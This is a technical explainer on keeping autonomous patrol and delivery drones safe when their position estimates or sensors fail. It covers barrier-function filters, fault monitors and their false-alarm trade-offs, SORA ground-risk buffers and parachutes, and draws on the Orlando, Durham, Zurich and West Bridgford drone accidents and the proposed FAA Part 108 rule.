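A drone should land before the rules conflict. From 30 metres up, it must descend at about 1.5 m/s or faster to land within 20 seconds. At 1 m/s, it would still be 10 metres up when the software could no longer guarantee which side of the fence the drone was on.

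The cap also assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly. A drone approaching at 9 m/s must brake at 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 m/s² to stay under the cap, but the patrol drone can brake at only 3 m/s². It can still stop within 13.5 metres, less than the 18 available. With 40 metres available, however, the cap is 20 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 67 metres. According to *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), a drone that controls its acceleration needs a "high-order" barrier function, which limits the acceleration as well. Simulations in the same paper showed that a drone can follow its planned path closely and still be unsafe.

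### When the error is larger than assumed

Dean and colleagues proved that their rule keeps the system safe as long as the error never exceeds ε. A misled sensor can break that condition. If the true error is E, and the drone is closer to the fence than it appears, the cap when it reaches the fence is

v = γ·(E − ε)

instead of zero. With an assumed error of 2 metres and a true one of 5, the software allows the drone to cross the fence at 1.5 m/s. In the drifting-mist example, the position was wrong by 12 metres after a minute. If that error made the fence appear farther away, the drone could cross it at 5 m/s, its normal patrol speed. The calculation is correct throughout, but it starts from a false assumption.

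Assuming an error of up to 12 metres would solve this case, but the drone could then never fly within 12 metres of the fence by its own estimate, which would make the fence harder to inspect. An error of 66 metres, like the false altitude at Pendleton, would still exceed the bound.

The researchers tested their method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When they shifted its measured tilt by 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11 degrees), a standard barrier function let it leave the safe range, while the measurement-robust version kept it inside. They then estimated position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. The robust version again kept the Segway safe, even though the largest error in the estimates was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed 0.2, which suggests that the margin had a little slack.

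An error bound derived from training images is less reliable in situations those images cover poorly. Dean and colleagues model the error as smaller when more training examples resemble the current situation. A camera model trained on clear nights has no examples resembling thick fog, so its measured accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in fog.

Newer methods adjust the margin during flight. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) enlarges the region that a simulated drone must avoid when the state estimator reports more uncertainty. When its filter first intervened, that region was on average 3.65 times as large as one calculated without the uncertainty. *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (2026) instead weakens the drone's corrections as its estimate gets worse, and reports 24 per cent less drift from the intended path.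 This avoids an abrupt switch and prevents the drone from reacting strongly to errors that exist only in its estimate.

Both ideas suit a blinded drone, because its estimator registers the growing uncertainty. They help much less when a sensor misleads the drone. In the drifting mist, every reading passes the innovation test, so the reported uncertainty and the margin both stay small.

### Tests of barrier functions

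*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three real flights through nine cylinders that stood in for trees and barrels. The planned path ran straight through the obstacles, and a barrier function running 250 times a second steered the drone around them. The flights are good evidence that the steering works. They are not good evidence that it would still work after a camera failure, because a motion-capture system measured the drone's position 240 times a second.

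Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, studied errors in a drone's estimate of its own position. They tested several filters at several levels of error, simulating 1,000 flights for each combination. In each flight, the drone headed for a goal behind an obstacle 0.5 metres wide. In a simpler version of the test, an error setting of 0.3 meant that the estimated position could be wrong by up to 0.3 metres along each axis.

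| Filter | Collisions, error setting 0.1 | Collisions, error setting 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Adjustable margin (R-CBF-QP) | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Safe for every possible state (Duality CBF) | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case margin (DMR-CBF) | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin (NMR-CBF) | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

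Without a filter, larger errors reduced collisions, probably because they pushed some flights off the straight line to the obstacle. The standard barrier function was almost perfect with small errors but failed in more than one flight in six with large ones.

The Duality CBF looks for a command that is safe wherever the drone might be. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, slowing down may be the only such command. In 2 to 3 per cent of the simulated flights, the drone avoided the obstacle but didn't reach its goal in time. The calculation is also too slow for a controller that runs 250 times a second. Such a controller has 4 milliseconds per step, and the filter took more than 45 on a desktop computer.

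Rober and colleagues designed the last two filters in the table. The DMR-CBF assumes the worst case for the motion that the command doesn't control, but uses the estimated state to choose which way to steer, so it can commit to one side of the obstacle. The NMR-CBF replaces the worst-case calculation with a margin learned by a neural network. It is faster and less cautious, but it has no mathematical guarantee and adds another complex component to a system meant to protect against them.

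The team also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot that walked between two obstacles. The robot's position estimate fell short of the true distance by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided the obstacles in all 10 trials with the learned version and in 7 of 10 with a standard barrier function. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the standard one about one time in ten, so the trials alone are modest evidence. The researchers had also set the assumed error to cover both the shortfall and the sideways error, which an operator could not do for an unanticipated error.

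Measured safety values can cross the limit even in a successful run. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot that avoided a pedestrian although its barrier value briefly became negative. Measurement noise and differences between the real robot and its mathematical model caused this. Designers should therefore place the barrier some distance in front of the obstacle.

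### Learning to recognise a failing camera

Barrier functions limit the damage from a bad estimate, but they don't restore the camera's view. Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017), in *Learning robust failure response for autonomous vision based flight*, taught a drone to recognise when its vision was likely to fail and to choose the simple manoeuvre most likely to help. Turning the camera away might help a drone facing a low sun, for example, but not one in fog.

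The team reported that the learned manoeuvres helped a real drone recover from vision failures. Saxena extended the work in *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight* (2017), with flights through a forest. In the later work, the drone could also make a manoeuvre before its vision failed if the software predicted that this would improve the flight.

Acting early has a clear advantage because the drone still has a good position estimate and a recent picture of its surroundings. But the manoeuvre still relies on uncertain information. Rotating on the spot is fairly safe, but flying sideways among trees could cause the collision that the manoeuvre was meant to prevent. The software also learns from past failures, so it may not recognise a new kind of failure. A patrol company could let the learned system choose only from manoeuvres that a simple monitor has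 approved.

*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) describes a more recent detector, a neural network installed on a physical drone's onboard computer. The network analyses sequences of sensor readings and flight commands, so it can flag a value that doesn't follow from the previous ones. For example, a drone at 100 and then 105 metres in a rising wind should next be near 110, so a reading of 50 is suspicious. If the network detects an anomaly, it blocks the command and can send the drone home or make it land.

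Tufekci and Tunc report that their detector is 98 per cent accurate for false satellite signals and several kinds of interference with the radio link. It doesn't analyse camera images, but it could still detect some effects of a misled camera, such as a sudden change of course. It might miss a position that drifts by 2 centimetres per reading, because each position follows plausibly from the previous one.

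Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, missing a problem and raising a false alarm. If 95 per cent of the data are normal, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95 per cent accurate. Suppose a detector checks the data once a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 2 per cent of normal checks. In a normal 20-minute patrol it makes 1,200 checks and raises 24 false alarms, too many for the drone to land each time.

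If the software requires three alarms in a row, false alarms fall to about one in 100 patrols, assuming they are independent. The true rate would be higher because false alarms are rarely independent. For example, a gust that lasts five seconds can trigger several in a row. Requiring three alarms also delays the response by up to three seconds, during which the patrol drone flies as much as 15 metres.

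### Missed faults and needless landings

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer faults but interrupts more flights without faults. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and the operator can choose between two sensitivity settings. The table shows what to expect in 10,000 flights, 10 of which have a fault.

| Setting | Missed faults | Needless landings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: misses 5% of faults, false alarm on 2% of flights | 0.5 | 200 |
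| Tolerant: misses 30% of faults, false alarm on 0.1% of flights | 3 | 10 |

The sensitive setting prevents 2.5 missed faults but causes 190 extra landings. It is the better choice if a missed fault does more than 76 times as much harm as a needless landing. That is very likely over a fenced yard, where the drone can land on empty tarmac. Beside a motorway, a needless landing can itself cause an accident, so the tolerant setting may be safer.

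With the sensitive setting, only about one alarm in 22 is real, so a remote pilot will probably start to dismiss them. The same is probably true of alarms from the tracker checks that react to ordinary umbrellas. A monitor that acts by itself avoids this problem, but its operator may be tempted to switch it off.

The choice is easier if a doubtful signal triggers only a mild response. On a first alarm, the drone could slow down, losing a few seconds. If the alarm lasts, it could hover or turn back, and it would land only when an independent sensor confirmed the fault or time ran out. NASA describes a similar escalation for Safeguard. The drone first stops and looks for another route, then makes an emergency landing, and loses power only if everything else fails. However, the limits have to leave time for each step. A drone flying at 5 m/s towards a fence 9 metres away would reach it in less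 than two seconds, so it has to brake on the first alarm.

Operators can measure a monitor's false alarms without risking needless landings. Ancel (2024) reports more than 100 flight experiments with systems that detect and respond to hazards. In the early ones, the onboard software recorded the manoeuvres it would have made, but the drone didn't carry them out. A patrol company could test a new monitor this way. It would need about 3,000 flights without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that false alarms affect fewer than one flight in 1,000. Five drones that each fly 12 patrols a night would make that many flights in 50 nights.

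Missed faults are harder to measure because real faults are rare. Engineers have to create them, for example by covering a lens during a flight over empty ground or by adding errors to recorded data.

### When the monitor uses the same sensor

A simple and thoroughly tested monitor can still fail if it uses the same sensor that is misleading the autopilot. Given the same false position, the autopilot steers towards the fence while the monitor calculates that the drone is well inside it. Similarly, Bulusu (2025), in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that monitors that check whether software is running correctly don't protect a machine against false sensor data, because correct software can process wrong numbers.

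Suppose the autopilot and the monitor use different position sources, and each source is wrong on one flight in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on only one flight in a million. But if a single cause, such as radio interference, makes both wrong on one flight in 10,000, joint failures are about 100 times as common. Reducing that common cause then improves safety far more than making either source more reliable.

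Young and colleagues therefore added a local system called Locata, which determines position from radio transmitters on the ground. They did not rely on a second satellite receiver because a building or interference can affect both receivers at once. Ground transmitters are hard to provide along every delivery route but practical on a fenced site, where the company can choose their positions and could place some with a clear line to the space under the bridge.

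A monitor with an independent position estimate can still protect the drone only from mapped hazards. To detect a newly raised crane, like the one at Tolleson, the monitor needs its own obstacle sensor, such as a radar.

The backup controller must also work without the failed sensor. Young and colleagues list the drone's power supply and data links among the dependencies that designers should examine, because a monitor that loses power together with the autopilot can't send a termination signal. A termination device can avoid this problem by acting when the monitor's regular signal stops, but then a loose connector could bring down a healthy drone.

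## Boundaries and parachutes: the Orlando and Zurich accidents

When a drone has strayed and no safety monitor has brought it back, the safety of people below depends on where it comes down and how hard it lands. A geofence can end the flight before the drone gets far, a strip of empty ground gives it somewhere to fall, and a parachute slows the fall. Accidents in Orlando, Zurich and the English town of West Bridgford tested these last protections or showed what happens without them. None of the accidents began with a blinded or misled camera, but a patrol drone that strayed because of its cameras would need the same protections.

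### Orlando: a fence in the wrong place

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements was flying a holiday light show with 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, when dozens of them collided and fell. One struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, and he needed open-heart surgery. The drones were Uvify IFOs, four-rotor craft about 27 centimetres wide that weighed just under a kilogram.

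The pilot had to set the show's centre and heading in its software, and got both slightly wrong. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's account of the agency's final report, gives errors of about 5 metres in the centre's position and 7 degrees in the heading. Together, the two errors moved the show about 18 metres (59 feet) towards the spectators.

Seven degrees sounds harmless, but the effect grows with the distance R from the centre:

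shift = R·θ = 0.122·R

with θ in radians. A point 105 metres out moves by nearly 13 metres. If the 5-metre error happens to point the same way, the total is about 18 metres.

The misplaced centre also made the software assign drones to the wrong flight paths. Several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided. When the pilot adjusted the centre, the new position reached only 498 of the 500 drones.

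The geofence moved with the show, and its setting was also out of date. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had cut the standard gap between the planned flight area and the fence from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The larger gap let the drones stray 4 metres further before reaching the fence, and put the fence 4 metres closer to the crowd.

FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) describes the last flight of the drone that hit the boy. It climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres), hovered briefly, and came down after registering an impact, presumably a collision with another drone. It reached 66 miles per hour (30 m/s) before it crossed the fence. Its last recorded speed was about 45 miles per hour (20 m/s), at which its kinetic energy was roughly 200 joules.

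At 30 m/s, a drone covers the extra 4 metres in 0.13 seconds and the 18-metre misalignment in 0.6 seconds. Even a correctly placed fence would have needed a lot of empty ground behind it, because a drone keeps moving after its motors stop. If it crosses the fence at 20 m/s and a height of 20 metres, it lands 40 metres beyond it, ignoring air resistance. The choice between a 1-metre and a 5-metre setting matters little compared with that distance. NASA's Safeguard unit allows for this by moving its boundary inwards as the drone speeds up.

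### The decision to continue

The pilot had flown about 300 shows in three years. After losing control of at least 43 drones, he let the rest continue. Searchers recovered 43, and about five more probably sank in the lake. He told investigators that pausing the show and recovering hundreds of drones in mid-air could have created further hazards. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without incident.

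It is unclear whether the pilot was right to continue the show, even though the decision turned out well. The drone that hit the boy had been in the air for less than a minute, so stopping the show afterwards could not have spared him. But some 450 drones were still flying with the same misplaced fence, and the pilot could hardly have known yet why the others had collided. Pausing also had risks, because a paused swarm drains its batteries while it hovers and then has to fly home by paths that may cross.

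Nobody can weigh all this properly in a few seconds while drones are flying above a crowd. The operator can do most of the weighing beforehand by simulating a pause at each stage of the show and giving the pilot a rule for each stage. A company flying several patrol drones faces the same choice on a smaller scale when one of them disappears.

### Checks that don't share the error

The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings. Five minutes before the show, the pilot was still dealing with drones that would not accept their launch data. He later said that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference.

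Sky Elements accepted the findings and said it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The press release *Drone Light Show Alliance Launches First Industry Standards for Safe, Compliant Operations* (Sky Elements Drones, 2026) adds that under a new FAA waiver the second pilot may do the checks remotely. A remote pilot can catch a 5 that should be a 1, but a wrong centre looks normal on a screen unless the pilot has a measurement of where the drones actually stand.

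The drones could supply that measurement, since each has a satellite receiver. Before take-off, software could compare their positions on the ground with the planned grid. Averaging the readings from hundreds of receivers removes most of the random error, but an error common to all of them would remain. At a patrol site, somebody can carry the drone to a few known points along the fence and check that the software shows the right distance to the boundary at each.

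A geofence also depends on the drone's own estimate of its position. In March 2025, a Uvify IFO, the same model as in Orlando, left a swarm of 540 over Durham in northern England. According to AAIB (2025), the operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's position and altitude estimates. The software registered a descent that wasn't happening and added thrust, so the drone climbed.

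The drone reached 196 metres, outside its geofence, before the motors cut out automatically. The organisers had kept a 60-metre-wide strip clear around the flying area, but the drone came down in a hedge 50 metres beyond that strip. A geofence that uses the same false altitude as the autopilot acts late, which may be why the drone got so high. The strip was too narrow because a drone that falls from a greater height has longer to drift.

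### How SORA sizes the buffer

European operators usually size such margins with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. In version 2.5, published in 2024, the operator draws several nested zones.

The innermost zone is the flight geography, where the drone flies when everything is normal. For a patrol drone, this might be a corridor extending 10 metres to either side of its route. The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography. If a gust pushes the drone into it, the drone must brake, turn back or land. At 5 m/s, the patrol drone needs a contingency volume at least 8.7 metres wide, the same margin as for the monitor beside the fence.

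If the drone reaches the outer edge of the contingency volume, the pilot or an automatic system ends the flight. The drone should then fall within the ground risk buffer, the strip of ground outside the permitted flight area. The simplest way to size the buffer is the one-to-one rule, which makes its width equal to the drone's height above the ground. For a multicopter, an operator can use a narrower buffer based on a calculation of the fall, if the authority accepts it.

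Suppose a drone flying at 15 m/s and a height of 60 metres loses control, and its motors stop two seconds later. It covers 15 × 2 = 30 metres in that time. Without air resistance, it then falls for √(2 × 60/9.8) = 3.5 seconds and travels another 52 metres. It lands 82 metres from where it lost control, but the rule gives a buffer of only 60 metres.

| Speed and height | 2 s delay | Fall | Total | Buffer by the rule |
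|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s at 30 m | 10 m | 12 m | 22 m | 30 m |
| 15 m/s at 30 m | 30 m | 37 m | 67 m | 30 m |
| 15 m/s at 60 m | 30 m | 52 m | 82 m | 60 m |
| 15 m/s at 120 m | 30 m | 74 m | 104 m | 120 m |

The rule can still be adequate at 60 metres if the contingency volume already includes the 30 metres the drone travels during the delay. The buffer then has to cover only the fall, with 8 metres to spare. If the operator instead measures the 60-metre buffer from the planned route, the drone can land 22 metres beyond it.

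Low, fast flight is where the rule fails outright. The fall alone carries the drone farther than its height whenever

h < 2v²/g

which at 15 m/s means any height below about 46 metres. At the patrol drone's 5 m/s, the limit is only 5 metres, so the rule leaves it a comfortable margin. Air resistance shortens the throw in still air, but a tailwind can lengthen it.

This assumes that something ends the flight. A drone that keeps flying at 15 m/s crosses a 60-metre buffer in four seconds. SORA 2.5 therefore also covers the area beyond the buffer. The more people are there, the stronger the operator's evidence must be that the drone will not reach it.

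The method combines these zones with a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. A parachute can lower the class, which matters a great deal in a city because nobody can clear a 100-metre strip on both sides of a delivery route.

### Zurich: why the parachute opened

On 9 May 2019, a delivery drone fell into a wood in Zurich, about 50 metres from a group of young children and their two teachers. Nobody was hurt. The drone, a Matternet M2, was a four-rotor craft with a maximum weight of 13.2 kilograms. It had just delivered blood samples for Swiss Post and was flying back empty to the University Hospital. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* reconstructs the flight from the drone's memory card.

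| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:37:35 | The drone takes off |
| 10:38:22 | At 12.5 m/s, all three IMUs begin to register growing vibration |
| 10:38:24 | The third IMU's readings depart from those of the other two |
| 10:38:46 | The disagreement passes a limit; the motors stop and the parachute comes out |
| 10:38:48 | Recorded time of impact |

Between the second and fourth entries, the drone pitched back and forth, repeatedly exceeding its 20-degree limit, much as Ingenuity had done on Flight 6. The cause of the vibration remains unknown, but the board considers a bird strike or a damaged propeller most likely. One propeller blade was missing from the crash site. The board ruled out wind because the breeze was light, and overload because the motors were drawing less current than on the outward flight.

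The drone carried three IMUs, but its software, based on a 2017 version of ArduPilot's multicopter code, could run only two filters at once. Matternet had set them to use the first and third IMUs, whose readings had matched well in tests that January. On the accident flight, the third IMU's readings diverged. With only two filters, the software could detect the disagreement but not identify which filter was wrong. The second IMU's readings still matched the first's, so a two-out-of-three vote, like the one on Amazon's older MK27, could have shown that the third was wrong.

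A newer version of the software could run three filters. A week before the accident, the maker of the flight controller had begun to recommend a setting that used all three IMUs. It published the advice in an online forum, which the Swiss investigators thought was the wrong place for a safety notice. The advice at first applied only to certain production batches, and Matternet said its controller was not from one of them.

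The company's later fix is only partly reassuring. Its two filters now use the first and second IMUs, whose mounts isolate them from vibration, with the third as a backup. This avoids the sensor that diverged, but a majority vote still can't settle a disagreement between two filters.

The parachute deployed about 22 seconds after the third IMU diverged. The flight director was following the drone's position over the mobile network but had no vibration data, and so had no reason to act. The software did not try a milder response first, such as slowing the drone down.

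An almost identical drone had crashed that January after losing its satellite signal. Its software also triggered the parachute within seconds, although the drone was still flying steadily and, in the board's view, could have landed under power. The board recommended that the drone try to end the flight in a controlled way before releasing the parachute. This advice also suits a blinded patrol drone, which can usually still stay level.

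### Why it did not hold

The parachute released successfully when a current melted the wire that held it in its container. A single rope, looped around one of the arms that carried the motors, connected the parachute to the drone. When the parachute filled with air, the jolt bent the aluminium, a sharp edge cut into the rope, and the rope snapped. The parachute drifted into trees 330 metres away.

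The drone fell from about 100 metres. The board says the fall took two seconds, but an object dropped from that height takes about 4.5 seconds to land, so either the height or the recorded time of impact must be wrong. Without air resistance, an 11.2-kilogram drone falling 100 metres would hit the ground with about 11,000 joules of kinetic energy.

The drone was flying at about 15 m/s when the motors stopped, and at that speed it would cover 50 metres in little more than three seconds. Under the one-to-one rule, a drone at a height of 100 metres needs a 100-metre horizontal buffer, and the children were well inside that distance.

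Nobody heard the siren that should have warned them, and investigators could hear it only faintly when they stood at the wreck. A warning can be useful even in a short fall. Police Professional's *Crash warning issued over police drones* describes an earlier case in which a motor failed and the pilot shouted at people to move while the drone fell for about five seconds, which is long enough for a person to take several steps if they know which way to go.

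An international standard for drone parachutes, ASTM F3322, had existed for eight months. It requires that sharp edges not damage the lines when the parachute opens. Matternet later removed the sharp edges, covered the contact points with steel, added a second cord and a 100-decibel siren, and tested the system to the standard. Switzerland's aviation office approved new flights under SORA version 2.0 after a third party validated the parachute.

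### What a working parachute achieves

The drone would have landed hard even with an intact rope. Matternet specified a descent at 3 to 5 m/s. At 5 m/s, a fully loaded drone has a kinetic energy of ½ × 13.2 × 5² = 165 joules, and the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board calculated about 118 joules for an empty one. A traditional threshold for fatal injury is 80 joules, a figure from military research in the early twentieth century. A 2021 FAA rule sets lower limits for flights over people, about 15 joules for one category of drone and 34 for another that may fly over people only with restrictions.

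The FAA's limits are based on the severity of the injury, so a drone that crumples or strikes a glancing blow may do less harm than its energy suggests. Still, the one-kilogram drone that nearly killed a child in Orlando carried only about a fifth more energy than a loaded M2 descending under a working parachute.

A bigger parachute helps, at a price. The square of the descent speed is proportional to mass divided by canopy area, so the landing energy follows

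E ∝ m²/A

The parachute would need about 3.5 times the area to cut the empty M2's impact energy from 118 joules to 34, and the drone would sink at 2.5 m/s instead of 4.6. A descent from 100 metres would take 41 seconds instead of 22, so in that morning's light wind of about 3 m/s the drone would drift roughly 120 metres instead of 65. Even with the original parachute, it would drift 174 metres in a wind of 8 m/s, the strongest steady wind Matternet allowed.

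A buffer equal to the height is therefore too narrow for a parachute whenever the wind blows faster than the drone sinks. A designer has to choose between a hard landing close by and a soft one farther away. Over a crowd, the soft landing is clearly better, but beside a motorway it may not be.

The energy of a parachute landing grows with the square of the drone's mass, so weight matters more than canopy area. A 2-kilogram patrol drone sinking at 4 m/s lands with only 16 joules. A parachute also needs height to open. If opening takes 1.5 seconds, the drone drops 11 metres first. That is acceptable from 30 metres, but from 8 metres the drone hits the ground before the parachute opens. The drone is therefore unprotected when it descends to inspect a gate, which is when it is closest to people.

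### West Bridgford: nine seconds

At about 4.23 a.m. on 1 June 2026, British police were using a 7.2-kilogram DJI Matrice 300 drone to search for suspects in West Bridgford, near Nottingham. The drone was about 380 feet (116 metres) up and 355 metres from its pilot when the controller displayed an instruction to land and check the motor arms, according to UKNIP's *Police Drone Crash in West Bridgford Could Have Killed* (2026), a news site's account of the AAIB's investigation.

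The pilot began to bring the drone back. Nine seconds after the first warning, others appeared, including one for the propulsion system. The pilot looked up and saw the drone falling. It hit a residential street, and its batteries landed on the footpath. Nobody was there, but the AAIB thought the drone would probably have killed anyone it struck. Flight data showed it falling at 19 m/s while still about 250 feet up. At that speed, it had about 1,300 joules of kinetic energy.

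No order from the pilot could have brought the drone down safely in that time. It would have had to fly at 39 m/s to cover 355 metres in nine seconds, or descend at 13 m/s to land on the spot. At a brisk 5 m/s, it would still have been 71 metres up when the arm failed. These figures leave out the time the pilot needed to read the message, which would be longer for somebody supervising several drones.

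The remaining option was to prevent the failure. The rear right arm, which folds for transport, had not locked properly and gave way in flight. UKNIP (2026), in an earlier article, notes that the police checklist did not require pilots to check the locks before every flight. The pilot had set the arms at the start of the shift and had not signed off the checks for either flight that morning. AAIB (2022) describes an earlier case in which a Matrice 300 fell in a residential part of Chester in 2021 after an arm folded just after launch. There were two similar accidents in England that year. The police now check that each collar is aligned, engaged and free of movement, and a second person repeats the check when one is available.

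More rotors would also help. After the Zurich accident, the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board compared drones whose motors each fail once in 1,600 hours. A four-rotor drone that cannot fly on three would crash once in 400 hours. The board put the chance of two failures on a six-rotor drone at one in 85,333 per hour, but its calculation counts each pair of motors twice, so the figure should be nearer one in 170,000. Both figures are valid only if motors fail independently, and a flock of birds or careless assembly could cause several to fail together.

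### Part 108

In the United States, companies have mostly needed individual exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), lists proposed requirements for remote identification, avoiding other aircraft and certifying operators. Like SORA, the proposal sorts areas by population density.

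The most disputed part concerns mid-air collisions. Drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the first round of comments were about right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026). The FAA took further comments on right of way and tracking devices until 11 February 2026.

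At the beginning of December 2026, the rule was still not final. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the text since 10 July, and that the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026), the transport department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, said the final version would closely follow the public proposal. A patrol company can therefore plan around the proposal, but it can't fly under the new rule until the final version takes effect.
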